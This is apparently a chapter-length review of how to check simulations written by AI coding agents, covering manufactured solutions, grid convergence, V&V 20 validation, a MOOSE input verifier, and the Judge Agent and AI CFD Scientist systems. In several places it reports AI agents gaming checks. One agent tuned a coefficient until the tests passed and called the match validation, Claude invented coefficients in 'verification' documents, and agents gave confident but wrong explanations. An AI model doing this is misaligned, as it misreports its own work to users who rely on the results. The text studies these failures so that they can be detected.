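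Steele and Werndl have continued to defend using the same data to tune a model and to confirm it. In *Model-Selection Theory*, they call the idea behind a general ban "too crude", but they accept that one piece of evidence must not count as two. An agent makes that mistake if it tunes a simulation to a set of measurements and then presents its agreement with them as a separate validation.

The best argument for preferring untuned predictions is that outsiders have limited information about a model. Frisch (2014), in *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning*, argues that a successful prediction can be evidence of good features that would otherwise be hard to detect. The philosopher Peter Lipton similarly argued that knowing a theorist had to fit the data is a reason to suspect a fudge. Both arguments apply strongly to code written by an agent. Steele and Werndl's calculation requires the user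 to know which alternatives the agent could have chosen and how plausible they were, and a report containing only "matches the reference to within 1%" omits this information. Until the user has it, a match the agent may have tuned for deserves much less weight than one it could not have tuned for.

### What the simulation can still show

The heat-engine code can calculate what follows from a given efficiency, but it can't determine the engine's actual efficiency. A cooling system has to remove 600 W if the efficiency is 0.40 and 900 W if it is only 0.10, which someone choosing a radiator may need to know.

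The code also shows how much the assumption matters. Each percentage point of efficiency moves 10 W between work and waste heat, so a designer whose radiator can handle 700 W needs an efficiency of at least 0.30 and may not need to find the exact value. In a larger simulation, where such effects are much harder to work out by hand, this kind of analysis can be the main reason to run the code.

A simulation can show that an assumption conflicts with something else its author believes. An efficiency of 0.60 exceeds the Carnot limit, so the efficiency or at least one of the two temperatures must be wrong. Passing this check doesn't show that all three values are right. A fair report would therefore read "assuming an efficiency of 0.40, the engine gives off 600 W of waste heat", without the word "confirms".

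### How to detect a circular result

The most direct method is to trace whether each important number came from a measurement, the user's request, a derivation, a default or a search for the best match. The expected values in the tests need tracing too. Nguyen recommends a compulsory step of asking what every tuned parameter means physically, because the agent answered correctly when asked about α but never raised the question itself. The answer still needs checking, since Claude invented coefficients in its "verification" documents for Schwartz. A user can search the reference program's source code for a number like α.

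Changing the assumed value is quicker and doesn't depend on the agent's explanation. If a user changes the engine's efficiency from 0.40 to 0.10 and the program still prints "physics validated", that message was not evidence for 0.40. If the printed efficiency also changes to 0.10, the program is only repeating its input. The user can also change another input that should affect the answer. Warming the cold side to 400 K should reduce the engine's work, so code that still prints 400 W probably uses a fixed efficiency.

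Nguyen suggests automating a version of this test. A program would set each tuned coefficient to an extreme value, such as zero, and rerun the comparison with the reference. If nothing changes, the coefficient may be unnecessary. If the comparison fails, the coefficient affects the result, and someone should be able to explain why. A failure doesn't prove that the coefficient is a fudge factor, because a simulation of a falling ball would also fail with gravity set to zero.

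A third method is to rerun the checks on a deliberately wrong model. For an inverse problem, this could mean creating the test data with drag and analysing them with a model that omits it. If the agent tuned the original simulation, it should tune the wrong one just as hard before the comparison. The blurring formula in Nguyen's project failed the checks as first written but passed once α was 0.27, so testing only the untuned version would have overstated how well the checks catch that error.

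The results give a rough likelihood ratio. If the intended model passes and four of five wrong models also pass after tuning, the ratio is 1/0.8, or 1.25. A simulation with a 50% chance of being right before the checks would have a 56% chance after passing them.

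## How can an evaluator check the code?

Evaluators have the best-developed tests for the narrowest question, whether the program solves its equations correctly. Roy's *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* ranks four of these tests. In the weakest, an expert judges whether the output seems right. A model that rates its own simulation by reading it has done no more than this. The other three, in increasing order of strength, are measuring the error against a known answer, checking that the error shrinks on finer grids, and checking that it shrinks at the rate theory predicts. Roy recommends the last because it is the hardest for faulty code to pass.

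### An exact answer for almost any equation

The strictest test compares the program's output with an exact solution, but few complicated equations have one. The known solutions often come from problems so simple that part of the equation drops out. In Roy's example, fluid fills the gap between two plates, one of which slides. The friction term depends on how the fluid's speed profile curves. Here the profile is a straight line, so the term is zero and a program with the wrong viscosity would still match the exact solution.

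The *method of manufactured solutions* avoids this problem by working backwards. The evaluator chooses the answer first and then finds a problem that has it. Take the equation −u″ = f, which describes the steady temperature u along a rod whose ends stay at zero. Here f is the heating at each point, and u″ is the second derivative of the temperature. The evaluator then takes four steps:

1. Choose an answer, such as u = sin(πx) for x between 0 and 1, which is zero at both ends.
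2. Differentiate it twice to get u″ = −π² sin(πx), so the heating must be f = π² sin(πx).
3. Give the program this f and run it on two grids, one with half the spacing of the other.
4. Compare each result with sin(πx) and record the largest error.

With 14 intervals, the standard second-order method is off by about 0.004, and with 28 intervals by about 0.001. The *observed order* is

p = ln(coarse error / fine error) / ln(ratio of spacings) = ln(0.004/0.001) / ln 2 = 2.

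In a second-order method, halving the spacing divides the error by four. If the error had fallen only from 0.004 to 0.002, the observed order would be 1, which exposes a fault in a method meant to be second order. An error of 0.002 might easily have passed a test that checked only whether the answer was close.

Nobody needs to have heated a rod in this way, because the test concerns mathematics only. Roache (2019), in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, shows that the same recipe works for nonlinear equations. One example is Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow:

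∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x − α ∂²u/∂x² = 0.

Roache chooses the answer u = A + sin(B), with B = x − Ct, and substitutes it into the left side. The result isn't zero but

Q = −C cos(B) + [A + sin(B)] cos(B) + α sin(B).

If the program solves the equation with Q on the right-hand side instead of zero, the exact answer is the one Roache chose. For larger systems, algebra software derives Q and writes it as code. An early use of the method tested about 1,800 lines of dense, machine-generated code that nobody could have checked by reading. Even for shorter programs, reading the code is a poor substitute for this test. Roache argues that an evaluator can read source code "interminably" and still be unable to claim verification.

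### Choosing an answer that exposes the fault

A badly chosen answer can hide a mistake. Suppose the user specifies the slope of the temperature at the rod's right-hand end instead of the temperature itself, and the program estimates that slope from the last two grid points, which is only first-order accurate. The table gives the largest errors from solving the rod's equation on both grids.

| Code and chosen answer | 14 intervals | 28 intervals | Observed order |
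| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct code, sin(πx) | 0.0042 | 0.0010 | 2 |
| Shortcut at the right-hand end, sin(πx) | 0.0132 | 0.0033 | 2 |
| Shortcut at the right-hand end, eˣ | 0.0952 | 0.0481 | 1 |
| Stray factor of 2 in front of u″, sin(πx) | 0.498 | 0.499 | 0 |

The shortcut's main error is proportional to the curvature of the answer at the right-hand end. Because sin(πx) has no curvature there, the faulty code appears to be second order when tested with it, but a test with eˣ reveals the fault. GPT-5.6 Sol's vibration test on a perfect cube had a similar weakness. Roy recommends smooth answers built from sines and exponentials, in which no derivative vanishes and no term in the equation dominates the others.

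With a suitable answer, the test is extremely sensitive. Analysts who at first doubt that it can find subtle mistakes sometimes later complain that it finds too many. Roache notes that a first-order formula at a single boundary point can reduce the whole solution to first order, even when it barely changes the size of the error.

With the stray factor of 2, the program instead converges to the wrong answer, so a finer grid doesn't help. The test also partly checks specification fidelity, provided that the evaluator derives f from the equation the user requested. A program with a diffusion coefficient of 1.0 would then fail if the user had asked for 30. If the agent derives f from its own mistaken equation, the code and the expected answer share the error and the test passes.

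The test only partly checks fidelity because it replaces the user's heating, edge values and starting state with invented ones. The program may handle the invented ones correctly and still have the wrong values in the user's actual run.

### Blind tests with planted mistakes

*Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (Salari and Knupp, 2000), a Sandia National Laboratories report, describes a test of the method. Knupp planted mistakes in a fluid-flow program that Salari had written and verified, and Salari then looked for them using manufactured solutions. According to Roache's account, there were 21 cases, including one "placebo" with no mistake. The method caught all ten coding errors that would have affected accuracy and several less serious ones, but it missed several that had no effect on the order of accuracy.

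This is strong evidence that the method works, though ten errors in one program can't establish its exact reliability. If faulty code had a 26% chance of passing, the method would still have about a 5% chance of catching all ten errors. Even at that pessimistic rate, correct code would be nearly four times as likely to pass as faulty code, assuming that correct code always passes. With only one placebo, the test provides very little evidence about false alarms. The conditions were also favourable, since Salari knew the program well.

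Some mistakes that the method can't detect don't affect the answer. A mistake in an iterative solver, for example, may only make it slower. But if the outer edge of an air flow simulation is too close to the wing, it causes an error that remains however fine the grid becomes. Roache recommends moving the edge to see whether the result changes. Each combination of program options also needs its own test, because a test can't reveal a mistake in an option it never switches on.

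The test can also miss a mistake whose effect shrinks at the same rate as the method's normal error. If the rod program had errors of 0.012 and 0.003, its observed order would be 2, as it should be, but both errors would be about three times too large. *Rigorous Code Verification* describes how to catch such a mistake by calculating the expected error on a particular grid and comparing it with the actual one. For the correct rod program, the largest error should be about π²h²/12, where h is the spacing. With 14 intervals, this is 0.0042, so an error of 0.012 would reveal the mistake.

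Manufactured solutions take some work because the program has to accept an arbitrary source term and someone has to derive that term correctly. Roache concedes the burden but points out that one good manufactured solution can replace a set of simpler tests. An agent that has written a new solver can usually add a source term easily. The developers of an established program such as MOOSE may have already done this testing, in which case a mistake is more likely to be in the user's input file.

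### How large is the error in one particular run?

Nobody knows the exact answer to a real problem, so the evaluator has to estimate the numerical error from how the results change as the grid gets finer, as with the time steps for the falling ball.

Suppose an agent calculates the drag coefficient of a car part as 1.040 on a coarse grid, 1.010 with half the spacing and 1.0025 with half of that. The change shrinks from 0.030 to 0.0075, so the observed order is

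p = ln(0.030/0.0075) / ln 2 = 2.

If the trend continues, the remaining changes will be a quarter of 0.0075, then a quarter of that, and so on. They add up to 0.0075/(2² − 1) = 0.0025, so the result on an infinitely fine grid would be about

1.0025 − 0.0025 = 1.000.

This step is *Richardson extrapolation*. Since the trend may not continue exactly, engineers often report a wider margin called the *grid convergence index*. It is the estimated error as a fraction of the finest result, multiplied by a safety factor, which is typically 1.25 for a study with three grids:

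1.25 × (0.0075/1.0025) / (2² − 1) ≈ 0.31%.

The evaluator can then report a drag coefficient of 1.0025 with a numerical uncertainty of about 0.31%, although the true error could be larger.

If the finest grid had instead given 0.995, the observed order would be 1, the extrapolated value 0.980 and the index 1.9%. For a supposedly second-order method, this would mean something was wrong or the grids were too coarse for the theory to apply. Either way, reporting 0.995 with a 0.31% margin would be misleading.

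The agent also has to let the iterations in each run converge before it compares grids. Roy advises keeping errors from rounding and unfinished iterations below one hundredth of the grid error. Roache warns that the default stopping rules in commercial flow programs are often much too loose.

Grid studies can catch errors that an item-by-item comparison of input files misses. A grid study would probably have shown that the two MooseBench meshes described earlier were too coarse for a thin layer. The elements were 3 to 16 times as wide as the layer in both the models' and the experts' files, but the problem wasn't visible from a single run.

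An evaluator has to repeat this work for every substantially different simulation. In three dimensions, halving the spacing multiplies the number of cells by eight, so a study with three grids can take a lot of computation. The evaluator can instead reduce the spacing by a third, which multiplies the number of cells by about 3.4.

### Reading the equations from an input file

None of these checks reliably shows whether the agent solved the problem the user asked for. For instance, the simulation of the ball without drag would pass a time-step study.

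Song and colleagues automated the missing comparison for MOOSE. Their verifier works because a MOOSE input file lists the terms of the equation one by one. One example, for fluid seeping through porous rock, contains a flow term with a coefficient of 10⁻⁹ and pressures of 10⁶ on the left edge and 0 on the right. It has no entry for the other edges, so MOOSE's no-flow default applies there. These lines are enough to reconstruct the whole problem without running the simulation.

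The verifier looks up each term in a table of 130 types and records which variable it affects, its coefficient and the region where it applies. It then puts the equation into a standard form. For example, it combines two diffusion terms for the same variable and region, with coefficients 2 and 3, into one with a coefficient of 5. Finally, it pairs each item with its counterpart in a reference specification and marks it as satisfied, violated or unresolved. In the porous rock example, it would mark the flow term as violated if the reference coefficient were 2 × 10⁻⁹, and as unresolved if the file took the coefficient from a table of values that the verifier can't interpret.

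A file passes only if every item is satisfied and the verifier can read everything in the file. The second condition is needed because a verifier that ignored unfamiliar terms would approve files without checking all of their contents.

Song and colleagues audited the verifier by altering the expert reference files. They made 962 harmless changes, such as renaming a variable or splitting one term into two equivalent ones, and the verifier accepted all of them. A simpler program that compared the files object by object flagged 742. They also made 1,313 changes to the physics, such as deleting a term, doubling a coefficient or reversing the sign of a reaction. The verifier accepted none of these. It flagged 1,286 and left nine unresolved, and the other 18 were deletions that left no equation to reconstruct.

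Some of the altered files were then run in MOOSE to check the labels "harmless" and "physics-changing". All 77 harmless changes left the solution unchanged, and 75 of 80 comparable changes to the physics altered it.

The audit was easier than real use, because each altered file was an expert's file with one change. The comparison of solutions from real model outputs, described earlier, gives a more realistic figure. Leaving out unresolved files, 42 of the 49 outputs within 1% of the reference solution had satisfied every check, compared with six of the 62 that were further off. The likelihood ratio of a satisfied verdict was therefore

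(42/49) / (6/62) ≈ 9.

This ratio is far better than the 1.1 for the software agents' own tests. Song and colleagues added one rule to the verifier after seeing an early version of this comparison, which could have made the verifier look better than it is. Without that rule, the ratio would still be about 8.

The verifier doesn't check the coordinate system, the mesh or whether the solver converged. It also matches literally, so it flags a correct file that uses different units or a mirror image of the requested shape. The same approach could work for other programs that express equations term by term, such as FEniCS and FiPy. In ordinary Python code, where the equation may be scattered across several functions, an evaluator would have to find the terms by hand or use a manufactured solution derived from the request.

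### When the specification is wrong

That result depended on expert references. A user with a new request doesn't have one, so someone has to write it, and it's tempting to have the same model write both the reference and the code.

Song and colleagues tested this with a repair experiment. Seven models each wrote down their interpretation of a request, then wrote an input file and had one chance to improve it. In one version, the model only reviewed the file against the request and its own interpretation. In another, it received the verifier's report of how the file differed from that interpretation.

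The report helped GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3-32B more than the self-check did, but it left GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna with worse files. For the other two models, the difference was too small to be clear. In the harmful cases, the model had often misread the request but written the right thing in the file. The verifier correctly reported that the file differed from the model's reading of the request, and the model then changed the file to match its misreading. This happened in 28 of the 35 cases where the report made GPT-5.4 mini's file worse, and in 30 of the 54 for GPT-5.4. The self-check led to this kind of damage in only two cases across both models.

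To confirm the cause, Song and colleagues corrected the errors in the models' readings a third at a time and repeated the repairs. The table shows how much higher the files scored for fidelity, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the verifier's report than after the self-check.

| Model | No errors corrected | One third | Two thirds | All correctable errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.037 | 0.000 | +0.026 | +0.038 |
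| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.018 | +0.025 | +0.041 | +0.047 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.048 | −0.021 | −0.001 | +0.012 |

The differences are modest, but for every model they rise at each step, going from harm to benefit. The files, the models and the form of the report stayed the same, so this is convincing evidence that the quality of the specification caused the change.

GPT-5.4 was among the models that the verifier's report hurt most, even though its readings were the most accurate of all seven models. Running the files would not have exposed the damage. For GPT-5.4, 143 files ran after the verifier's report and 138 after the self-check, so a user who checked only whether files ran would have preferred the set produced after the report, which was worse.

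An evaluator's time is therefore probably best spent on the specification. A list of the requested terms, coefficients and edge conditions is much shorter than the code, and the user can often check it without knowing how to program. It's safest to write the list before looking at the agent's version, because it's easy to accept a plausible but wrong entry after reading it.

### The Judge Agent

*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) presents a system that automates many of the numerical checks. Yang reports that the system reduced silent failures, meaning wrong answers delivered without a warning, from 42% to 1.5%. Yang is the paper's only author and the sole founder of NextGen PlatformAI, which develops the system. The paper describes this as a significant conflict of interest.

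The system divides the work between three agents. The first turns the user's request into a specification that lists the region, the equations, the boundary and initial conditions, the required outputs and the tolerance. The Judge then makes five checks before anything runs:

- whether the units agree
- whether the boundary and initial conditions are complete and compatible
- whether the problem has a single stable solution that the numerical method will approach
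- what type of problem it is
- whether the calculation is affordable

If the specification passes, the third agent writes and runs the code. The Judge then checks the result for conservation, symmetry and physically impossible values, and checks how well it satisfies the equations. The Judge can send work back for redesign up to three times.

The final checks can catch errors such as a wrong assumption about scan angles. In one example, the system worked without the Judge and assumed that the X-ray angles in simulated CT scan data covered 360 degrees, but they covered only 180. The test image it reconstructed had doubled edges and 5,326 negative values, which are impossible because tissue can't absorb a negative amount of X-rays.

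Yang tested 134 cases. Without the Judge, 56 ended in silent failure. The checks before the run reduced this to eight, and the checks after the run reduced it to two. But Yang had used 12 of the cases to design the checks, and had written another 50 to cause trouble. The remaining 72 are the best evidence. Twelve outside scientists each supplied six problems they had already solved with their own tools, and a coordinator with no link to the company collected all the problems before the system ran any.

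On these 72 problems, the success rate rose from 53% without the Judge to 89% with it (95% interval 80% to 95%). Of the eight problems that still failed, the Judge rejected five, three of which were ill-posed. Two others ran out of memory, and one produced a wrong answer.

A gain this large is unlikely to be chance, but some of it may come from the extra attempts rather than the checks, because only the Judge sends faulty work back for redesign. The 1.5% is also uncertain. Two failures in 134 cases are compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, and Yang says the figure should count as a lower bound. Both failures involved problems with more than one possible solution, such as a column that can buckle either way. Yang proposes rerunning such cases with slightly different inputs to see whether the answer changes abruptly, but has not yet tested the idea.

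The specification is again the weak point, because a language model writes it. Given 20 deliberately vague or incomplete requests, the first agent wrote the wrong equations four times. Yang reports in one passage that the Judge caught all four and in another that it catches 75%. The errors it caught had inconsistent units or a physically impossible parameter, but many wrong equations have neither fault.

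The ball without drag is one of them. Its units agree, its starting height and speed are specified, it has a single stable solution, and it conserves energy. If the first agent had left drag out of the specification, it isn't obvious that any of the Judge's checks, as Yang describes them, would have caught the omission. The outside scientists compared the final answers with their own, and their tests suggest that such omissions were uncommon on their problems. A user who doesn't already have the answer can't make that comparison.

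### Correct code and untested physics

A simulation can pass all of these checks and still misrepresent the real system, because the evaluator has compared it only with mathematics and the user's instructions. Even if the program solves its equations at the expected rate, the grid is fine enough, and every term matches the request, the equations or the numbers in the request may not describe that system. For instance, the ball's terminal speed of 43 m/s was only an assumption.

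Roache gives an example of how a program can pass a mathematical test even though its physics is wrong. An analyst may test a shock-wave program on a flow at 20 times the speed of sound, because a very accurate approximate solution exists at that speed. The program may treat air as a perfect gas, which real air isn't at that speed. This doesn't affect the test, since the solution makes the same assumption, but passing is no reason to trust the program's predictions for a real vehicle flying that fast.

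The code checks should still come first. Besides the risk that errors cancel, an undetected mistake makes a match with an experiment hard to reproduce. Another team that programs the same model correctly will get a different result and may not be able to find out why. Roache reports that flow programs supposedly using the same turbulence model have often disagreed because of such mistakes or because the model's description was incomplete.

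## How can an evaluator check the physics?

An evaluator has to compare the simulation with measurements to check its physics. Roache (2008) writes in *Validation* that "no experimental data means no validation." Roache adds that some people resist this rule because they want the approval that the word "validation" implies without the work of an experiment.

### What a validation has to specify

The measurements must not have been used to build or tune the simulation. If they were, a match may mean as little as the one Nguyen's agent reached with its factor of 0.27.

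Holding back some data for testing helps only if nobody later tunes the model to it. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) describes groundwater modellers who tune a model to one part of their data and test it on the rest. The model usually does badly on the test, so the modellers adjust it again, and the second part becomes tuning data too. An agent that sees the result of every comparison can repeat this cycle many times in an afternoon.

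A validation also covers only certain quantities and conditions. Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, argues that people can validate a calculation or a range of calculations, but not a code. ASME's *VVUQ Intro Module Part 3 Validation* (2025) calls the tested conditions validation points, which together form the validation domain. Radar readings of balls dropped from 50 to 150 m would support a predicted landing speed for a 100 m drop. They would be much weaker evidence for a 1,000 m drop, and no evidence for how far the wind carries the ball.

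Engineers disagree about whether a validation needs a stated use. The standard definition of validation mentions one, but Roache points out that someone who tested a turbulence model decades ago could not have foreseen every later use, and nobody needs to repeat the test for each. He prefers to separate measuring a model's accuracy from deciding whether that accuracy is good enough, since a 5% error in pressure may be acceptable for one project but not for another. A user who has to act on a simulation needs both steps, and the second requires a stated use.

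### Measuring the disagreement

ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), known as V&V 20, gives a method for the first step. Suppose a simulation predicts that a heat exchanger transfers 105 W, and an experiment measures 100 W. The comparison error is the simulated value minus the measured one:

E = S − D = 105 − 100 = 5 W.

This isn't necessarily the error in the model's physics, because three other errors contribute to it:

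E = model error + numerical error + input error − measurement error.

The evaluator can't know these errors but can estimate how large the last three are likely to be. A grid study gives the numerical uncertainty. For the input uncertainty, the evaluator varies uncertain inputs, such as the air speed, and sees how much the result changes. The experimenters supply the uncertainty of the measurement. If the three are 1, 3 and 2 W and the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is

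u = √(1² + 3² + 2²) = √14 ≈ 3.7 W.

If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 95% chance that the model error is within 2u of E. Here that range is 5 ± 7.5 W, or −2.5 to 12.5 W. It includes both zero and 12 W, so the comparison doesn't show whether the physics is right or wrong.

This calculation treats 1, 3 and 2 W as standard uncertainties, which describe the typical size of an error. Engineers often quote wider 95% margins instead, as the Workshop on CFD Uncertainty Analysis (2008) does in its simplified version of the method. If the three figures were already 95% margins, the range would be 5 ± 3.7 W, which excludes zero. If a report gives "±3 W" without specifying which kind of margin it is, an evaluator may not be able to tell whether the range includes zero.

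The formula also fails if the errors are linked. For example, if the simulation and the experimenters' own calculation use the same wrong value for the heat capacity of air, both results shift and the error partly cancels in E. The simulation must also match the conditions of the experiment. *On the Challenges of Validation Exercises of Two-Dimensional Models* (Eça, Kerkvliet and Toxopeus, 2025) notes that analysts often compare experiments with two-dimensional simulations, which can't strictly reproduce the experimental conditions.

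Suppose a radar measures the falling ball's landing speed as 33.0 m/s, with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 m/s. The code without drag predicts 44.3 m/s, so its model error is between about 10 and 12 m/s, and the model is clearly missing something important. The code with drag predicts 34.8 m/s. If its assumed terminal speed of 43 m/s is uncertain by 3 m/s, the prediction is uncertain by about 1.2 m/s, and the model error is between −0.7 and 4.3 m/s. This range includes zero, so the measurement is consistent with the drag equation, but it doesn't determine the terminal speed.

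### Why large uncertainties make a comparison easy to pass

If a comparison counts as a pass whenever the range includes zero, the least certain simulations pass most easily. In the table, the heat exchanger's disagreement stays at 5 W and only the input uncertainty changes. The last column compares a model with no error to one that predicts 10 W too much, assuming errors follow a bell curve.

| Input uncertainty | Combined uncertainty | Range for the model error | Includes zero? | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
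| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 W | 2.4 W | 0.1 to 9.9 W | no | about 50 |
| 3 W | 3.7 W | −2.5 to 12.5 W | yes | 3.8 |
| 10 W | 10.2 W | −15.5 to 25.5 W | yes | 1.1 |

With an input uncertainty of 10 W, the correct model would pass 95% of the time and the wrong one 85% of the time, so a pass is almost no evidence that a model is correct. The workshop's procedure describes such a model error as lost in the "noise level". An agent could turn a failure into a pass by assuming a larger input uncertainty, without changing the simulation or the data.

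The V&V 20 method estimates the model error for one quantity at one set of conditions. Eça, Dowding and Roache (2020) stress in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* that it isn't a pass/fail exercise. A range of −15.5 to 25.5 W is an honest result that shows readers how little the comparison established, which the word "passed" would hide.

The evaluator can also set the input uncertainty to zero and treat the chosen inputs as part of the model, so that a wrong input counts as a model error. The disagreement is still 5 W, but the range becomes 5 ± 4.5 W, which excludes zero. This choice is reasonable if the user wants to judge the delivered simulation as a whole, including the numbers the agent assumed.

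### Right results with wrong explanations

Users often need predictions for conditions that nobody has tested. They then rely on the agent's explanation of a result as well as the result itself, and the agent can get the result right but the explanation wrong.

*Position* (Eulig, 2026) studied this with a simulated light sensor in glacial ice. Muons and electrons both produce flashes of light in ice. A muon travels along a straight track, while an electron quickly sets off a compact shower of other particles. Coding agents used Geant4, an established program for simulating particles in matter, to test whether the arrival times of the light could distinguish the two. One good method is to measure the share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first. At a distance of 10 m, this share is about 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

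Eulig ran 28 trials with four prompts. The first asked an open question. The second added five required steps, including one to challenge the conclusions. The third supplied the formula for the good method and the physics behind it. The fourth included partly false background information, claiming that electrons produce a larger share of early light.

The table counts the trials in which an agent reached a right-looking result but gave a wrong explanation.

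| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open question | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Five compulsory steps | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Formula supplied | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Partly false background | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

A trial counted if it met two conditions. First, the agent's method had to reproduce the claimed result on the data the agent had presented as evidence. Second, the agent's explanation had to contradict its own data, or the agent had to claim a general rule that its tests at one or two distances didn't support.

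The three open-question cases involved the same mistake. The agents measured early light as the share of photons in the first 20–25% of each event's duration. At 10 m, this share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents concluded that the compact shower produces a sharper first burst. But the window ranged from 4–5 ns for a 20 ns event to 20–25 ns for a 100 ns event. At 10 m, electron events contained about eight times as many photons, so they were more likely to include a few very late ones, which lengthened the window. The method separated electrons from muons at that distance mainly because electron events were brighter. At 25 m, where both kinds of event had only about four photons, the difference disappeared.

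In one trial, Claude correctly rejected the false claim about early light because its data contradicted the claim. It then chose a different measure, the spread of the arrival times, and said that a muon's track produces a spread of 10–15 ns. But its own table gave 6.7 ns for muons at 10 m, barely more than the 6.5 ns for electrons.

### Changing the conditions

Eulig's main test for such errors is to use the explanation to predict the result under conditions that the agent didn't use to support it. The evaluator then runs the simulation under those conditions, or looks up the result if it already exists. In one trial, Gemini 2.5 Flash argued that electron showers spread the light over a longer time than muons do at every distance. This matched its data at 10 m, where the spreads were 5.7 ns for electrons and 4.7 ns for muons. But muons had the larger spread at 20 m (10.3 ns versus 9.1 ns)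 and at 25 m (8.8 ns versus 6.6 ns).

This test flagged four of the seven cases. The other three, which had the variable window, needed a second test that recalculated the early light with the known good method. An evaluator can run the second test only if someone already knows such a method. Eulig also designed both tests after classifying the trials, so finding all seven cases doesn't show how many new ones the tests would catch.

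The test can also reject a correct prediction. In another of the four cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed that muons always have the wider spread, but its own run at 25 m gave the opposite order. When Eulig pooled all the runs at that distance, muons did have the wider spread. The order was reversed in 5 of the 26 single runs at 25 m, so a correct prediction would fail there about one time in five. The agent's rule was still too general, because the pooled spreads were nearly equal at 10 m. An evaluator who uses this test should first estimate the random variation between runs.

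The study is small and covers one problem, with models that are no longer current. Eulig classified all the trials alone. A trial could not count as wrong if the agent didn't explain its final method, so the rates partly reflect how often agents gave explanations. Eulig concludes that the failure occurs but makes no claim about how common it is. The compulsory steps had opposite results with Claude and Gemini, though two Gemini trials are too few to show that the steps caused harm.

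Eulig's test used a trusted simulator to supply the answer under the new conditions, but a user who is checking the simulator itself doesn't have a trusted one to compare it with. Suppose the agent that left out drag explains that landing speed grows with the square root of height. Its code will print 62.6 m/s for a 200 m drop, which matches the explanation. A real ball with a terminal speed of 43 m/s would land at about 40 m/s, but only a measurement or a separate, trusted calculation could reveal the difference.

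### When there are no measurements

In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) argue that engineers can verify code with a high degree of confidence, and that validation is the major bottleneck. Sometimes the measurement needed to validate a simulation can't be made, as with the full-scale failure of a nuclear containment building, but an evaluator can still collect weaker evidence.

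Limiting cases are usually the easiest checks to run. If an evaluator sets the ball's terminal speed extremely high, drag should become negligible and the landing speed should approach 44.3 m/s. Code that fails this test has a mistake. But the test covers only the parts of the model that still matter in that limit, so code that passes may still have the wrong drag law. Drag proportional to speed, for example, would also disappear.

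When nobody can test a whole system, experiments can still test parts of it. For the containment building, engineers could measure how samples of its concrete crack and how a small replica fails under pressure. Combining the results still requires assumptions about how the parts interact. A report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, lists the difference between a model and reality as a separate source of uncertainty that remains even with the best possible inputs. Precise data on the concrete therefore wouldn't make the building's simulation exact.

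It also helps if the related experiments differ from one another. Oreskes and colleagues argue that success under varied conditions supports the ideas behind a model, and that failures help show where it stops working. They were replying to engineers working on a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, who argued that testing a model under conditions irrelevant to the regulations wastes resources and can lead people to reject an adequate model. Oreskes and colleagues accept that this sometimes happens.

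Agreement with an established program is useful too, but it doesn't test any physical assumptions the two programs share. Roache considers a program that solves simplified flow equations and agrees with one that solves the full equations. He calls this "justification" rather than validation, because the agreement supports the simplification but not the turbulence model that both programs use. Schwartz's comparison with EVENT2 had the same limit.

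If none of this is enough, the agent can make a narrower claim, as with the heat engine's assumed efficiency. For example, it can say that a ball with a terminal speed of 43 m/s lands at 34.8 m/s if drag grows as the square of speed. The agent can support that claim without a radar reading because it is only about the equation.

### How AI CFD Scientist looks for physical errors

*AI CFD Scientist* (Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that tries to detect unphysical results automatically. The system uses GPT-5.5 to plan fluid dynamics studies, run them in OpenFOAM and write papers about them.

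After each run, the system selects and plots quantities from the results. A model that can read images then checks whether the plots show the expected features and match the request. This model can accept the run, trigger a revision or trigger a new run. The system also compares the results with those from a slightly finer mesh and flags any quantity that changes by more than 5%.

In one task, the system had to compare how well four turbulence models predict where flow that separates from the wall at a step reattaches downstream. The extracted distances were all negative, and three of the four were identical. The image check flagged the problem, and the system declined to rank the models. Two general-purpose AI research systems ranked their turbulence models without comparing them with an experiment.

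Declining was better than publishing an unsupported ranking, but it wasn't validation. The task used the geometry of a well-known experiment by Driver and Seegmiller, whose published measurements had served as the validation case for the 2008 workshop. The request included a comparison with those measurements, but the researchers didn't give the system the data.

To test the image check, Somasekharan and colleagues took four accepted simulations and planted four faults in each, one at a time. They deleted a requested output, changed the request to require an unattainable value, replaced data with zeros, or cut the run short. The check flagged 14 of the 16 faulty cases. The two it missed were shortened runs in which the researchers had also changed the planned end time, so the plots looked complete. The researchers recommend adding a numerical test of whether the flow has settled.

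But the check also flagged all four simulations with no planted fault, so it approved only two of the 20 cases, both of them faulty. The researchers explain that the requests for the clean cases mentioned outputs that the test's limited set of plots didn't show, and that the system draws more plots in normal use. This is plausible, and the check may work much better in practice, but this test provides no evidence that it can tell good simulations from bad ones. The test also can't show whether the check would notice a realistic-looking flow with the wrong viscosity, because none of the planted faults changed the equations or the material properties.

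The system used a limiting case in another task, where the agent added an adjustable correction to a standard turbulence model. With the correction set to zero, the new code gave the same maximum speed as the original to four decimal places. This is good evidence that the agent hadn't broken the existing model, but it can't show that the correction is right, because the correction was switched off.

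The paper's main scientific result came from an open-ended search for a better turbulence model, tested on flow over a row of identical hills. After 44 attempts, the system found a correction that reduced the error in wall friction by 7.89%. The correction strengthens or weakens the modelled turbulence in four patches at fixed places along the hill. Each patch has a strength, a position, a width and a height, so the correction has 16 adjustable numbers.

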